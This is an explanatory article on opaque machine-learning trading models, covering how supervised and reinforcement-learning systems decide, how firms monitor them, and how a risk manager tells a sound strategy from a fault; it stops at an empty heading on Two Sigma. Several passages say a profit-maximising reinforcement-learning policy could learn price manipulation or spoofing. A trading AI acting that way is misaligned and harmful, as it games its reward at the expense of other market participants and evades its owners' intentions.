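# Opaque trading models: telling a sound strategy from a technical fault

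## How learned trading models decide, and why their decisions are hard to read

A trading algorithm is a program that decides on orders and sends them to a market. For most of the history of electronic trading, programmers turned traders' ideas into rules by hand, and anyone who could read the code could work out why the program bought or sold. Over the past decade or so, trading firms have replaced parts of that code with models that learn their behaviour from data. Many of these models are opaque, or "black boxes": people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot reliably state the reasons for a given output. This matters most when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly, because the same odd run of trades can come from a sound strategy or a technical fault. A sound strategy earns money from a real, repeatable and lawful pattern. A technical fault is an error in code, data, configuration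 or training that makes the algorithm act in a way its owners did not intend.

Suppose an algorithm at a small trading firm normally buys and sells a retailer's shares a few hundred at a time, in roughly equal amounts. At 10:40 one morning it stops selling. For six minutes it only buys, while the price falls, until it holds four times its usual number of shares, which is still within the firm's limits. Then the price rises, and the firm is $30,000 ahead. The algorithm is still buying when the risk manager calls the developer, who can confirm which version is running and list the several hundred numbers it uses as inputs, but can't say why it stopped selling. The model may have picked up a real pattern. The price may have been about to rise anyway, in which case the firm was lucky. A data feed may have frozen at 10:40 and left the model working from stale prices. Or the firm's own buying may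 have pushed the price up in a way that a regulator would question. The $30,000 gain is consistent with all four explanations.

### The order book and the people around it

An order book is an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders add to it with limit orders, which specify a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. The highest buy price is the bid, the lowest sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades immediately at whatever prices are available.

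*Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, a technical article from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm, describes a buy order for 1,750 shares with a limit of 166.01. It arrives when sellers are offering 500 shares at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01. The buyer gets all 750, and the order for the remaining 1,000 becomes the new best bid at 166.01. The order has raised both the bid and the ask, so any further shares will cost more. Traders call this market impact, and it means that an algorithm's own orders change the data it receives a moment later.

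Developers usually turn the raw order book into features, measured quantities such as the imbalance between buy and sell orders. They tend to use many versions of the same feature. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator, gives the example of using order-book imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds as separate inputs. Training uses past data or simulated trading to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts. Retraining repeats this with newer data. Once the algorithm is live, the firm follows its profit and loss (P&L), the money it makes or loses over a period.

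Quantitative researchers and developers ("quants") build and train the model, and traders run the algorithm that contains it. Risk managers and compliance staff oversee both, and the firm answers to a financial supervisor. *AI in Trading* (2026), an account of current practice by the industry-led Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), calls for two identifiable people for each AI trading agent: a code owner, and a business owner who oversees its use and risks.

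### Predicting a price or choosing an order

Most learned models in trading come from supervised learning. Developers supply many past cases together with the right answer, for instance the state of the order book at some moment and whether the price had risen one second later, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's answers come as close as possible to the right ones. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this kind, the estimated probability that the price will rise is

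p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and b is a constant. A neural network puts many layers of such weighted sums between the features and the output. Both kinds of model only produce a number, and a person has written the rule that turns it into an order, such as "if p is above 0.6, buy 100 shares".

Reinforcement learning does away with that rule. Nobody supplies right answers. The system tries actions, normally in a simulated market, and receives a numerical reward that depends on how things went. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely in similar situations. The result is a policy, a learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy that maximises the expected discounted reward:

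E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ], with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the randomness of the market and of the policy's own choices. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The formula doesn't specify a method. Rubtsov (2022) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for financial institutions, that people use the payoff to communicate what they want to achieve, and the learner has to find out how.

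The AFM distinguishes between implicitly and explicitly machine-learning-based algorithms. In an implicit algorithm, a model supplies a value, such as a predicted price, at a defined point in otherwise conventional code. In an explicit one, the model is in effect the algorithm. The regulator's main example is a reinforcement-learning policy that decides when and how to trade. The programmer of an implicit algorithm specifies which action follows each prediction, while the programmer of an explicit one specifies the possible actions but does not know in advance which the model will take.

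The regulator acknowledges in a footnote that this distinction is not entirely firm. When a model with a thousand features replaces a trader's rule of thumb for predicting where the price is heading, the logic of the decision has arguably changed completely, even though the surrounding code has stayed the same.

### One order book through both designs

In the Canadian example, 500 shares are on offer at 166.00 just before the buy order arrives. Suppose the best bid is 165.99 for 1,500 shares. (The numbers from here on are illustrative.) The imbalance, measured as the bid size minus the offer size, divided by their sum, is (1,500 − 500) / 2,000 = 0.5.

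In the supervised design, the model takes that 0.5 along with several hundred other features and outputs p = 0.64. The hand-written rule compares 0.64 with its threshold of 0.6 and sends an order to buy 100 shares at 166.00. A risk manager can see that the rule sent the order because the forecast was above the threshold. The only obscure part is why the model gave 0.64 and not 0.55. She can also check each forecast against the price one second later and count how often the model was right over a day. FMSB argues that a firm can measure the accuracy of a price forecast after the event even where it cannot attribute the forecast to particular inputs.

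Suppose a reinforcement-learning policy receives the same order book. It must buy 20,000 shares by the close and has 12,000 left to buy. This example follows the design of Aiden, RBC's execution system, as RBC Borealis describes it. The input contains several hundred features. Some describe the market, and others describe the system's own trading, such as how aggressive it has been recently and how many shares remain. The output is a probability for each of a few actions, from doing nothing to buying immediately at the ask. For example, the policy might assign 0.20 to doing nothing, 0.45 to leaving a buy order at the bid and 0.35 to buying immediately. The system then draws one action at random according to those probabilities, and separate code turns the action into a specific limit order.

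Suppose the draw comes out as "buy immediately". The order that reaches the exchange may be identical to the one from the supervised design, but the risk manager has far less information to judge it by. She can't point to a threshold that triggered it. The same order book might have led to a different order if 500 shares were left to buy instead of 12,000, and because the draw is random, even an identical situation might have. She also can't check the decision a second later, because it contained no forecast. RBC's reward depends on the gap between the prices Aiden achieves and the market's volume-weighted average price over the whole period, and that average isn't known until the period ends.

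Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026), a report on an internship project at the American algorithmic trading firm, compares the two approaches directly. The interns gave the same short-term price predictions to a hand-written rule and to several reinforcement-learning policies, each of which had to trade towards a target position by the end of a simulated day. The rule trades a steady slice when the forecast is favourable, trades everything left when time is running short relative to the stock's volatility, and otherwise waits.

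One of the learned policies, trained with a method called soft actor-critic, had no such summary. Small changes in the situation produced large changes in its actions, and plots of its decisions showed spikes that the interns could not clearly explain. They concluded that the policy had most likely fitted noise in the training data. It still earned more in the simulator than the hand-written rule, at every level of forecast accuracy they tried. A policy trained with another method, proximal policy optimisation, had clean decision boundaries and earned even more, so a learned policy does not need erratic decisions to be profitable. This was an intern project in a simulator built from historical data, so it is weak evidence about live trading, but it illustrates the difficulty a risk manager faces when a policy looks profitable and even its makers distrust it.

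### Where the opacity comes from

A policy learned by trial and reward can still be readable. Rubtsov demonstrates the method on the game of Nim, in which two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match loses. A computer played 25,000 games from a pile of eight against an opponent that moved at random, and recorded the average payoff of each move at each pile size in a table of twenty numbers. The table shows that the best opening is to take three matches. A reader can verify this by hand, because the opponent then faces five matches and, whatever they take, the player can leave them exactly one.

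A market has too many possible situations for such a table. If two hundred features could each take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰⁰ situations. Developers therefore use a neural network to approximate the table, but the network's weights do not correspond to situations that a person could look up. Supervised models are also hard to read when they have many features. The firms that the AFM studied used hundreds and sometimes thousands of features, and a thousand features form 499,500 pairs. Many of the features were combinations of others, and the regulator notes that something as basic as order-book imbalance might enter a model through ten such combinations. Even in a plain logistic regression, where a person can read every weight, three nearly identical versions of one feature can split its influence, so that each weight is misleading on its own.

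Many of the patterns also lack an economic explanation. A trader who writes a rule generally has a reason for it, for example that heavy buying tends to push prices up. A training procedure needs no such reason, and the AFM observes that developers can add a feature because it improves predictions, without understanding why it does. A pattern without an explanation may still be real, and firms use these models in large part to find patterns that people would have missed. But without an explanation, firms lose one of the usual ways to tell a real regularity from overfitting, which is the fitting of a model to accidents of its training data that will not recur. Financial data contain many such accidents. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) quotes a senior director at a large British quantitative hedge fund who contrasted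 markets with face recognition, where there is at least "something behind the data".

Firms in the Dutch sample also retrained their algorithms regularly, updating the weights, so what a risk manager learned about an algorithm in March might no longer hold in April, even though its name and surrounding code were the same. The AFM asks when a retrained algorithm becomes a new one, but leaves the question open. The answer matters in practice because a firm that treats each retrained version as the old one may be comparing today's behaviour with the record of a model it no longer uses.

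Reinforcement learning is particularly affected by delayed reward, which may arrive only after thousands of decisions. Researchers call the difficulty of working out which decisions contributed to it the temporal credit assignment problem. Training deals with this statistically, over a very large number of simulated runs, but someone looking at a single live trade sees only part of one run. A purchase that loses money at 10:45 may be a blunder, or it may help achieve a better average price at the close. The reward also discourages only the behaviour its designers thought to penalise, and for that reason the AFM considers it likely that a profit-maximising policy could learn to manipulate prices.

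Secrecy inside the firm also makes a model's decisions harder to understand. In slides on the Aiden project, Taylor describes the system's inputs as core trade secrets and says the researchers knew only some of them. Some of a model's apparent opacity can therefore come from restricted access to information, which a firm can fix more easily than it can simplify a neural network.

A strange-looking trade is harder to judge than a strange move in Go, though people sometimes defend such trades by comparing the two. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but AlphaGo won that game within hours. A win does not strictly prove that any single move was right. However, Go has fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear result, and experts could study the position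 until they understood the move's purpose. Markets rarely offer any of these advantages. Nobody can rerun the morning without the firm's orders to see where the price would have gone, and a profit at the close may have nothing to do with the trade in question.

### How widely firms use learned models

The best-known figures come from the AFM's inquiry. In 2022 the regulator surveyed and interviewed a sample of Dutch firms that trade at high frequency with their own money, and it published the results in 2023. At these firms, 80 to 100% of the algorithms trading equities and futures had a machine-learning component. Nearly all of the models were supervised, ranging from linear regression to neural networks. They predicted prices, mainly from the state of the order book, and hand-written code acted on the predictions. The AFM found no reinforcement learning, though some firms said such algorithms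 might use it in the near future. The regulator warned that the sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general and that new technology might soon make the findings out of date. It also found that answers could depend on how it phrased its questions. A firm might say that it did not use machine learning in trading, then say yes when asked whether a model supplied any of the prices or volatilities that its algorithms relied on.

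By February 2026, FMSB's practitioners were describing a similar picture. Firms still most often used AI in trading as an input to a larger system, for example to forecast prices or estimate liquidity. Some also used it for parts of the system's logic, such as choosing the venue for an order. The practitioners knew of no fully autonomous market-facing system, and they reported that limits on price, size and position were kept outside the AI. Reinforcement learning appears in two illustrative case studies in their account. FMSB based the account on discussions with its own members and gives no counts, so it is better evidence of what large firms are willing to describe than of everything they run.

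Reinforcement learning has nonetheless reached live markets, mostly for jobs narrower than running a whole strategy. RBC Capital Markets launched the Aiden platform in 2020 and later added a second algorithm. According to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, a Risk.net report, the suite was live for equities and the bank planned to extend the technology to currencies and interest rates. Rubtsov names JP Morgan's derivatives business and OPTrust, a Canadian pension fund, as other early users. This is consistent with the Dutch finding, because the AFM looked only at algorithms that make the investment decision themselves, while Aiden carries out a decision that a client has already made.

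Exchanges can use learned models too. Nasdaq's midpoint extended life order, an order type for patient investors, trades halfway between the best bid and ask, and only after a short wait. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) allowed Nasdaq to let a reinforcement-learning model set the length of that wait. Every 30 seconds, for each stock, the model takes in 142 data points and either leaves the wait unchanged or lengthens or shortens it by a quarter or half of a millisecond. Nasdaq retrains the model weekly, outside market hours, and deploys the new version only if it performs better than the old one. In simulation, the model raised the share of matched orders by 20.3% and reduced adverse price moves after a trade by 11.4%.

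In the filing, Nasdaq listed all of the model's inputs and how strongly each one "currently" correlates with the model's decisions. Most trading firms disclose much less. But these correlations are only tendencies, and they do not explain why the model made any particular change to the wait.

In these examples, the developers have tightly limited what the policy can decide. Aiden picks a level of aggressiveness and other code writes the order, while Nasdaq's model can only make small adjustments to a timer. Both systems are explicit in the AFM's sense for one small decision and conventional for everything around it. Reinforcement learning will probably keep entering markets this way for some time. The research literature is a poor guide to how well it works there. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) criticizes many studies of reinforcement learning for order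 execution for testing it without enough realism.

### What practitioners make of models they cannot explain

The fullest evidence on how people in finance deal with opaque models comes from Hansen and Borch's interview study. Between late 2017 and late 2020, their research team interviewed 182 people at hedge funds, trading firms, brokers, banks, exchanges, data vendors and regulators, and observed work at several firms. The article concentrates on the 45 interviewees who were applying, or had applied, machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. Its main finding is that firms adopt these models to reduce their uncertainty about the market but take on a new uncertainty about the model. Hansen and Borch call this critical model uncertainty, meaning the inability to explain how and why a model, particularly a neural network, arrives at its predictions and decisions.

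In one of their cases, a quant at a large British hedge fund described a model that had done well in ten years of backtests, which are trials of a strategy on past data. He called it "the best we had ever done", but senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where the predictions came from. The quant thought this a shame, and perhaps it was, but the managers were right to want more evidence than the backtests unless the developers had kept some of those ten years aside for testing. An overfitted model also performs very well on the data that shaped it. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning users raised overfitting as a concern, and several interviewees preferred simpler models partly for that reason. A smaller group of firms had committed entirely to complex ones.

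These interviews ended in 2020 and cannot show how often firms reject such models. One of the two researchers later drew on 213 interviews for *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading* (Borch, 2022) and again found little insight into how and why some machine-learning systems produce their trading rules. He also found that moving from human-defined rules to some forms of machine learning changes what firms risk not knowing, particularly how a system will cope when markets change dramatically.

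Most of the Dutch high-frequency firms, by contrast, told the AFM that they had little concern about explanations, because an algorithm should be judged by its orders. Speed may explain some of the difference. A firm whose model predicts the price one second ahead gets thousands of results a day to judge it by. A fund whose model holds positions for months may wait years for enough results to tell a good model from a lucky one, and until then an explanation is one of the few other kinds of evidence it could use.

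## Noticing unusual behaviour and listing its possible causes

Most of the Dutch firms wanted to judge an algorithm by its orders, and a risk manager has little else to go on in the first minutes of unusual behaviour. FMSB's practitioners also want firms to concentrate on monitoring outputs, and they expect attempts to explain how complex models work internally to run into practical limits. Monitoring outputs can show that an algorithm has started to behave differently, but it rarely shows why, so the risk manager also needs a list of possible causes and a rough idea of how likely each one is.

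### What a monitor can see

Every order leaves a record of its time, price, size and outcome, and a firm can compute most of what it needs from these records without looking inside the model. The order rate is the number of orders per second or minute, and the cancellation rate is the share of orders that the algorithm withdraws before they trade. Turnover is the value traded over a period. Position is the quantity held at a given moment, and concentration is how much of that position is in a few securities. In the retailer example, the order rate may have looked normal all morning, but the balance between buying and selling changed at 10:40, and then the position changed too.

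A monitor can also check the data going into the model: how long ago each feature last changed, how many values are missing, and whether the values lie within the range of the training data. These checks should reveal a frozen price feed within seconds. Min and Borch report in *Systemic failures and organizational risk* that high-speed firms trade on fast feeds from individual exchanges and check these against the slower consolidated feed that combines them.

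A check that compares data feeds can itself mislead. On 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within an hour, the New York Stock Exchange's data on the public feed ran more than 20 seconds late for several stocks, while its direct feeds were less than a hundredth of a second late. Many firms' systems detected the mismatch and automatically stopped trading, although the data they traded on were barely late. Official investigators concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role in the crash, but Min and Borch draw on later research that describes them as critical.

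Monitoring can also fail. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables that connected Tyler Capital, a London firm trading entirely with machine learning, to its system beside the exchange's computers in Illinois. The system kept trading unaffected, but staff could no longer follow its orders closely. They tried a slower tool from the exchange, judged it inadequate and, after almost 30 minutes, used the kill switch, which cancels an algorithm's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. The firm had seen nothing wrong with the trading, but stopped it because staff could no longer be sure of noticing a problem.

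### Building a baseline

A baseline describes what an algorithm normally does. In the simplest version, the firm takes one measure, such as the position at 10:45, over the previous 60 trading days and calculates the mean m and the standard deviation s, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. The deviation score for today's value x is

z = (x − m) / s

Suppose the retailer algorithm has held 3,000 shares on average at that time of day, with a standard deviation of 1,500. At 12,000 shares, z = 6. If positions followed a bell curve, a score of 6 would practically never occur by chance. Trading data contain many more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, so the firm should also count how often the score has been this high before. If it has happened on three of the past 500 days, the risk manager can look up the cause on each of those days.

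The baseline should also account for market conditions. *Realtime market microstructure analysis* (2013) proposes a way to do this for many orders at once. A practitioner selects characteristics that describe the market context, the system derives "anomaly detectors" from them for each order, and a statistical procedure then looks for the detectors that explain poor performance. If twenty orders are doing badly and all of them are in stocks whose spreads have just widened, the risk manager can investigate them as one problem.

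Bursts of activity are a common source of false alarms, because trades tend to set off more trades. Statisticians often describe this with a Hawkes process, in which the expected rate of trading at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the baseline rate and the sum runs over all earlier trades, at times tᵢ. Each trade immediately raises the rate by α, and this increase fades at rate β. On average, one trade directly sets off α/β others. If μ is one trade per second and α/β is 0.8, the long-run average is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 trades per second. Four trades in five are then reactions to other trades, so bursts are normal in such a market. *Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2026) filters anomalies out of order-book data before analysis. It measures self-excitation but does not use it to reject data, because self-excitation may be genuine market behaviour.

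The same paper rejects data partly by using an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual combinations of measures. It repeatedly divides the data at random and treats a point as unusual if few divisions separate it from the rest. The method also suits trading algorithms. High turnover is normal on a busy day, and one-sided buying is normal for some strategies in a rising market, but an algorithm may never before have combined the two in a quiet, falling market.

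Even a good score produces many false alarms. A firm that scores ten measures for each of 200 algorithms every five minutes generates 156,000 scores in a trading day of six and a half hours. If one in a thousand scores for normal behaviour crosses the alarm threshold, staff will get about 156 false alarms a day. Scores are therefore more useful for deciding what to look at first than for diagnosing what is wrong.

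### Splitting profit into explained and unexplained parts

Profit and loss (P&L) needs its own baseline. Total P&L is a poor one because it mixes the algorithm's decisions with the movement of the whole market. Unexplained P&L is what remains after the firm accounts for known market movements and risk factors. Suppose another of the firm's algorithms, which holds retail shares overnight, makes $40,000 in a day. It began the day with $2 million of shares that typically move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. The market rose 0.5%, which accounts for $12,000 of the profit. Retail shares did 0.3% better than that rise would imply, which accounts for another $6,000. The remaining $22,000 is unexplained.

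| Source of profit | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Market rise, on shares held overnight | $2,000,000 × 1.2 × 0.5% | $12,000 |
| Extra rise in retail shares, on the same holding | $2,000,000 × 0.3% | $6,000 |
| Market and sector moves, on shares bought that day | Same method, trade by trade | $4,000 |
| Spread earned on the day's trades | 200,000 shares × $0.01 | $2,000 |
| Fees | 200,000 shares × $0.005 | −$1,000 |
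| **Explained** | | **$23,000** |
| **Unexplained** | $40,000 − $23,000 | **$17,000** |

If the algorithm's daily profit averages $10,000 with a standard deviation of $25,000, a day's profit that is 1.2 standard deviations above average would not attract attention. But the unexplained part of that day's profit may still be unusual. If that part averages $500 with a standard deviation of $4,000, it could be 4.1 standard deviations above its own average. The algorithm may have become better at choosing shares, or somebody may have recorded a trade at the wrong price.

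American banks with large trading operations have had to make a daily split of this kind under the Volcker rule, which restricts their trading on their own account. The text published by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2020), requires a bank to attribute profit on existing positions to specific risk factors, put the rest in a residual category and escalate any significant unexplained gain or loss. But a bank may report the profit on positions opened the same day as one figure, without attributing it to any source. The retailer algorithm's $30,000 would fall entirely within that figure, so a firm with fast algorithms needs a more detailed split than the rule requires.

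An explained profit can still come from a fault. If a coding error makes an algorithm buy ten times the intended number of shares and the market then rises, the rise explains the whole gain. Splitting profit into explained and unexplained parts only tests whether the recorded positions and prices account for the money. The position monitor has to check whether the algorithm should have held those positions.

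### Why gains deserve the same inquiry as losses

The retailer algorithm was in profit because the price rose. If the price had fallen, the same decision would have lost money, and nobody would have hesitated to investigate. When a fault leads an algorithm to take a position, chance often determines whether the position makes or loses money, so a firm that investigates only losses will miss many of its faults until they become expensive. Investigating only losses is even less likely to catch manipulation, which normally makes money.

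The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the then British regulator fined the Swiss bank UBS £29.7 million, shows how a firm can fail to question an unusual gain. One London desk recorded net revenue of $9 million in all of 2010. Revenue reached $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and stood at $52 million by the second, rising several times more than the desk's risk limits. Its managers did not ask where the money came from. The team that validated profit and loss did not seek a detailed explanation, even though the desk's end-of-day positions could not account for the profit. On one occasion when the desk exceeded its limits that summer, its supervisor congratulated it on the day's profit while reminding it to ask permission. In September, UBS discovered that a trader had been hiding real positions behind fictitious trades. Closing those positions brought the loss to $2.3 billion.

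This was fraud by a person, so it is of little help in understanding how learned models fail. The managers' reaction is more relevant. They had expected revenue to rise somewhat after a reorganisation and an increase in the limits, so they found the growth easy to accept. The owners of a learning algorithm can always explain growth just as conveniently by saying that the model has improved.

### The clearing bank's telephone call

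Outsiders who monitor an algorithm have less information. Hansen and Borch describe the clearing division of a large European bank, which settles its clients' derivatives trades and finances their positions. If a client's losses exceed the collateral it has deposited, the bank may have to bear the rest. The division's risk team already had a statistical model that estimated how much each client's portfolio could lose by the next day. But that model assumed normal market conditions and could not detect when a client's trading program had malfunctioned.

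The bank was by then storing data on eight to ten million transactions a day, and the head of the team thought his team could use it. He hired a machine-learning specialist, and the team adopted an unsupervised neural network, which learns the usual patterns in data without labelled examples of right and wrong. It flags clients whose trading departs from their own past pattern. His example was a client that normally makes one trade a second, or one every fifteen minutes, and suddenly makes ten thousand in a second. He would then call the client and ask whether something was wrong or whether it had changed its strategy.

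The call works well when the client knows the answer. A client running hand-written rules can check the code and say either that it launched a new strategy that morning, or that it didn't and will stop the program at once. A client with an opaque model may honestly reply that it has changed nothing, because the same model can behave very differently when the market enters a state the client's staff have never seen. The staff may know no more than the bank about why the behaviour changed. The bank's detector is also a neural network, so the risk manager may not be able to tell the client exactly which part of the pattern triggered the flag.

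Even then, the call is worth making. It alerts somebody who can check the feeds and stop the algorithm, and the bank can find out whether the client has recently retrained the model or released new code. If the client can't explain the trades, it is much better for it to say it has stopped the algorithm than that the algorithm is making money, and the second answer gives the bank reason to ask for more collateral. But the call can't distinguish a sound strategy from a fault. At ten thousand trades a second, a client would also make 600,000 trades in the minute it might take to reach someone, so only automatic limits can contain an error at that speed.

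*Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief* reports a more relaxed view. The risk chief of Man AHL, a quantitative investment manager, considers monitoring learning algorithms similar to monitoring human portfolio managers, in that the risk manager has to get to know them. That is a fair description of building a baseline. But a human portfolio manager who departs from usual habits can at least offer a reason, which the risk manager can test against the facts.

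### Baselines for models that are meant to change

Firms use learned models partly because they respond to market conditions that nobody wrote a rule for. In new conditions, comparing such a model's behaviour with a fixed baseline will raise an alarm whether the model is working or broken. Suppose 80% of an algorithm's trades are buys in one kind of market and 20% in another. Compared with its average of 50%, its behaviour will look unusual in both.

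One remedy is to use a separate baseline for each market regime, a period when the market behaves in roughly the same way. *Online Learning of Order Flow and Market Impact* (2023) uses Bayesian change-point detection, which updates the probability that a new regime has begun with each new observation. The paper connects regimes with large investors who split a big order into many small ones, which can sustain buying or selling pressure for a long time. If such a regime began at 10:40, the retailer algorithm's one-sided buying looks more reasonable. But the risk manager will have little data on how the algorithm behaves in a regime that is only a few minutes old.

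Another remedy is a rolling baseline, which the firm recalculates every day from the most recent data. It adjusts to legitimate change but also to a slow fault. Suppose an algorithm's position grows by 2% every trading day. Once the growth has lasted more than 20 days, each day's position will be about 22% above a 20-day rolling baseline, with a score of about 1.9. After 60 days the position is more than three times its original size, and no single day has looked alarming. A firm can guard against this by keeping a second baseline, fixed when it approved the model, and by setting limits on size and permitted securities that no adaptation may change.

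### Seven possible causes

The risk manager learns from an alarm only that behaviour has changed. Some possible causes lie outside the algorithm's code. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, two dealers use reinforcement learning to quote prices for corporate bonds. If their policies are similar, both may withdraw their quotes at once and cause a sharp price move that neither would have caused alone. A policy may also treat the effect of its own trades as a market signal and buy more because its buying has pushed up the price. Or it may learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders to trade. A regulator could treat that as spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

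Spoofing is difficult to prove from public data. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, train a model to flag suspicious order-book sequences for an expert, whose judgements help to rank later cases. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) looks for orders that would have been worth placing for a spoofer. It acknowledges that nobody can detect manipulation with certainty without traders' identities, and an outsider may not see the genuine order that the spoofer wants to fill. A firm investigating its own algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it has a record of every order on both sides.

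An employee may also have changed the model. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* reports the SEC's allegation that a modeller at Two Sigma, an American investment firm, secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of the firm's other models. According to the complaint, Two Sigma then traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. The SEC put the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more, which the firm repaid. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports that, according to the criminal indictment, the changes raised his pay for one year to about $23 million. If the allegations are true, the changes continued for some 21 months even though they affected things a monitor can see from outside the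 model. Comparing the models' forecasts would probably have helped, since models built to be different should not suddenly agree.

The table lists the main causes and a way to test for each. Replay means feeding recorded inputs to the same version of an algorithm to see whether it produces the same orders.

| Possible cause | Signs it tends to leave | Test that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
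| Sound adaptation | Behaviour changes along with the market or after a planned retraining; gains come from many trades | See whether the new behaviour keeps earning money on data that arrive later |
| Luck | A few trades or one price move produce most of the gain | Remove the best few trades, then test whether chance could produce the record |
| Overfitted or outdated pattern | Live results fall short of backtests from the start, or fade over weeks, while code and data appear sound | Compare results on the training data with results on data the model has never seen |
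| Technical fault | Behaviour changes abruptly, often at a release, a restart or a feed problem; inputs are stale, missing or impossible | Compare data feeds and replay the recorded inputs |
| Unauthorised change | Behaviour changes with no release on record; forecasts begin to match another model's | Compare the running code, weights and settings with the approved copies |
| Other firms' trading | Unrelated algorithms behave oddly at the same time; spreads widen and offers disappear | Compare with market-wide data and with algorithms that use a different model |
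| Unlawful strategy | Large orders on one side vanish when small orders on the other side trade; profit follows price moves that the algorithm's own orders caused | Have compliance staff review the full sequence of orders, including cancelled ones |

More than one of these causes can apply at once. A frozen feed may cause the buying while the profit comes from luck, and a manipulative policy may pass every replay because it is doing what it learned to do. The risk manager should therefore keep looking after one test gives a positive result.

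### How likely is a fault?

People tend to judge a cause by how well it fits what they see, and to forget how common it is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(fault | pattern) = P(pattern | fault) × P(fault) / P(pattern)

Suppose that technical faults cause 1 in 200 of a firm's unusual episodes, and that one-sided buying into a falling price occurs in 50% of faults and 5% of other episodes. Out of 20,000 unusual episodes, 100 are faults, and 50 of those show the pattern. Of the other 19,900 episodes, 995 show it. When a risk manager sees the pattern, the probability of a fault is therefore 50 / 1,045, or 4.8%. That is almost ten times the 0.5% probability before seeing the pattern, but a fault is still unlikely.

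The other 95% includes luck, overfitting, unauthorised changes and unlawful trading as well as sound adaptation. Even if a fault is unlikely, whether the firm should let the algorithm run depends on how much a fault could cost.

Further evidence can quickly change the probability of a fault. Suppose the risk manager finds that a price feed stopped updating at 10:40, and that this is 50 times as likely during a fault as otherwise. The odds of a fault go from 50 against 995 to 2,500 against 995, and the probability rises to about 72%. This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known. A large position and a large profit on it would not be independent, since the position largely produces the profit, and counting both would overstate the probability of a fault.

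The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If faults cause 1 in 20 unusual episodes, as they might in the hours after a software release, the buying pattern alone raises the probability of a fault to 34%. A firm can estimate the starting figure only if it records every alarm and its cause. For a model it retrained last week, that record will be short, so the risk manager will have to use a figure from earlier versions or similar algorithms.

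## Checking for a technical fault

A risk manager can look for most technical faults without understanding the model. The checks compare records of the data the algorithm received, the orders it sent, the version that was running and the version the firm had approved. The risk manager confirms that the recorded inputs were correct before replaying them, and identifies which version actually traded before comparing it with the previous one, because the later checks prove little without the earlier ones. The firm can pause the algorithm at any point, without waiting for the checks to finish.

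| Check | A clean result largely rules out | A bad result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Nothing yet, but the later checks depend on it | Gaps in the record, which weaken every later check |
| Compare the running code, settings and weights with the approved copies | A botched release, or a change since approval | The version that differs, and every trade it sent |
| Verify input data and timestamps | Frozen, missing or misordered data | Decisions based on false data, possibly by a good model |
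| Reconcile orders, fills and positions | Duplicate orders, lost fills, a wrong position fed back to the model | The software between the model and the exchange |
| Replay the episode through the same version | With correct inputs, a fault in the software around the model | An unrecorded influence on the model, or a flaw in the replay |
| Run the previous version on the same inputs | If it acts the same way, the latest update as the cause | If it acts differently, the update, which may have been a mistake or an improvement |

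### Keeping the evidence and confirming the version

The firm should check the logs before trying the usual fix of restarting the program, because a restart wipes the program's memory, including the recent orders and running averages that the model was using as inputs. If the developer restarts the retailer algorithm at 10:50 and it goes back to buying and selling in equal amounts, nobody can tell whether the restart fixed a fault or the market changed. A useful log holds every market message with its arrival time, the features computed from it, the model's output, any random draw, the order sent and the exchange's reply. The firm should keep a copy where the people who built the model cannot edit it.

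Next, the firm compares the running version with the approved one. A hash function makes this quick by turning a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The firm has to compare the code, settings and weights on every server. A reviewer might notice a threshold of 6.0 that should be 0.6 in a hand-written rule, but nobody would notice one altered weight among ten million. Matching fingerprints show that the approved version was trading, but the firm may still have been wrong to approve it.

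### Altered parameters at Two Sigma

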